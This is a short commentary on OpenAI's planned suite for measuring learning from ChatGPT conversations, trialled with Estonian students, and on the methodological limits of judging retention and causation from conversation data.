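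OpenAI concluded that exam scores and short trials miss too much, and is developing a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford. The suite's software finds moments in ChatGPT conversations when someone is learning, grades them, and tracks changes in that person's persistence and recall over time. The suite also includes standard tests of memory and critical thinking, and can add exam results where schools provide them. OpenAI and its partners are studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months.

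Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure for its own product. The scepticism is fair, although OpenAI has outside partners and intends to release the measurement suite publicly. A more specific problem is that ChatGPT conversations mostly record what people do while help is available. A student may stop asking about quadratics because they have learned to solve them or because they have given up.

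Following people for months doesn't by itself show what AI caused, either. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, says that showing retention requires a later assessment, and showing that AI caused the learning also requires a suitable comparison. OpenAI says it is validating the suite in a randomised trial. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls the evidence so far "early and mixed" and describes a research network, the Learning Lab, meant to continue as new models come out. Its researchers could learn a lot by checking whether students whose conversations get high grades also do better a month later on a test without ChatGPT.
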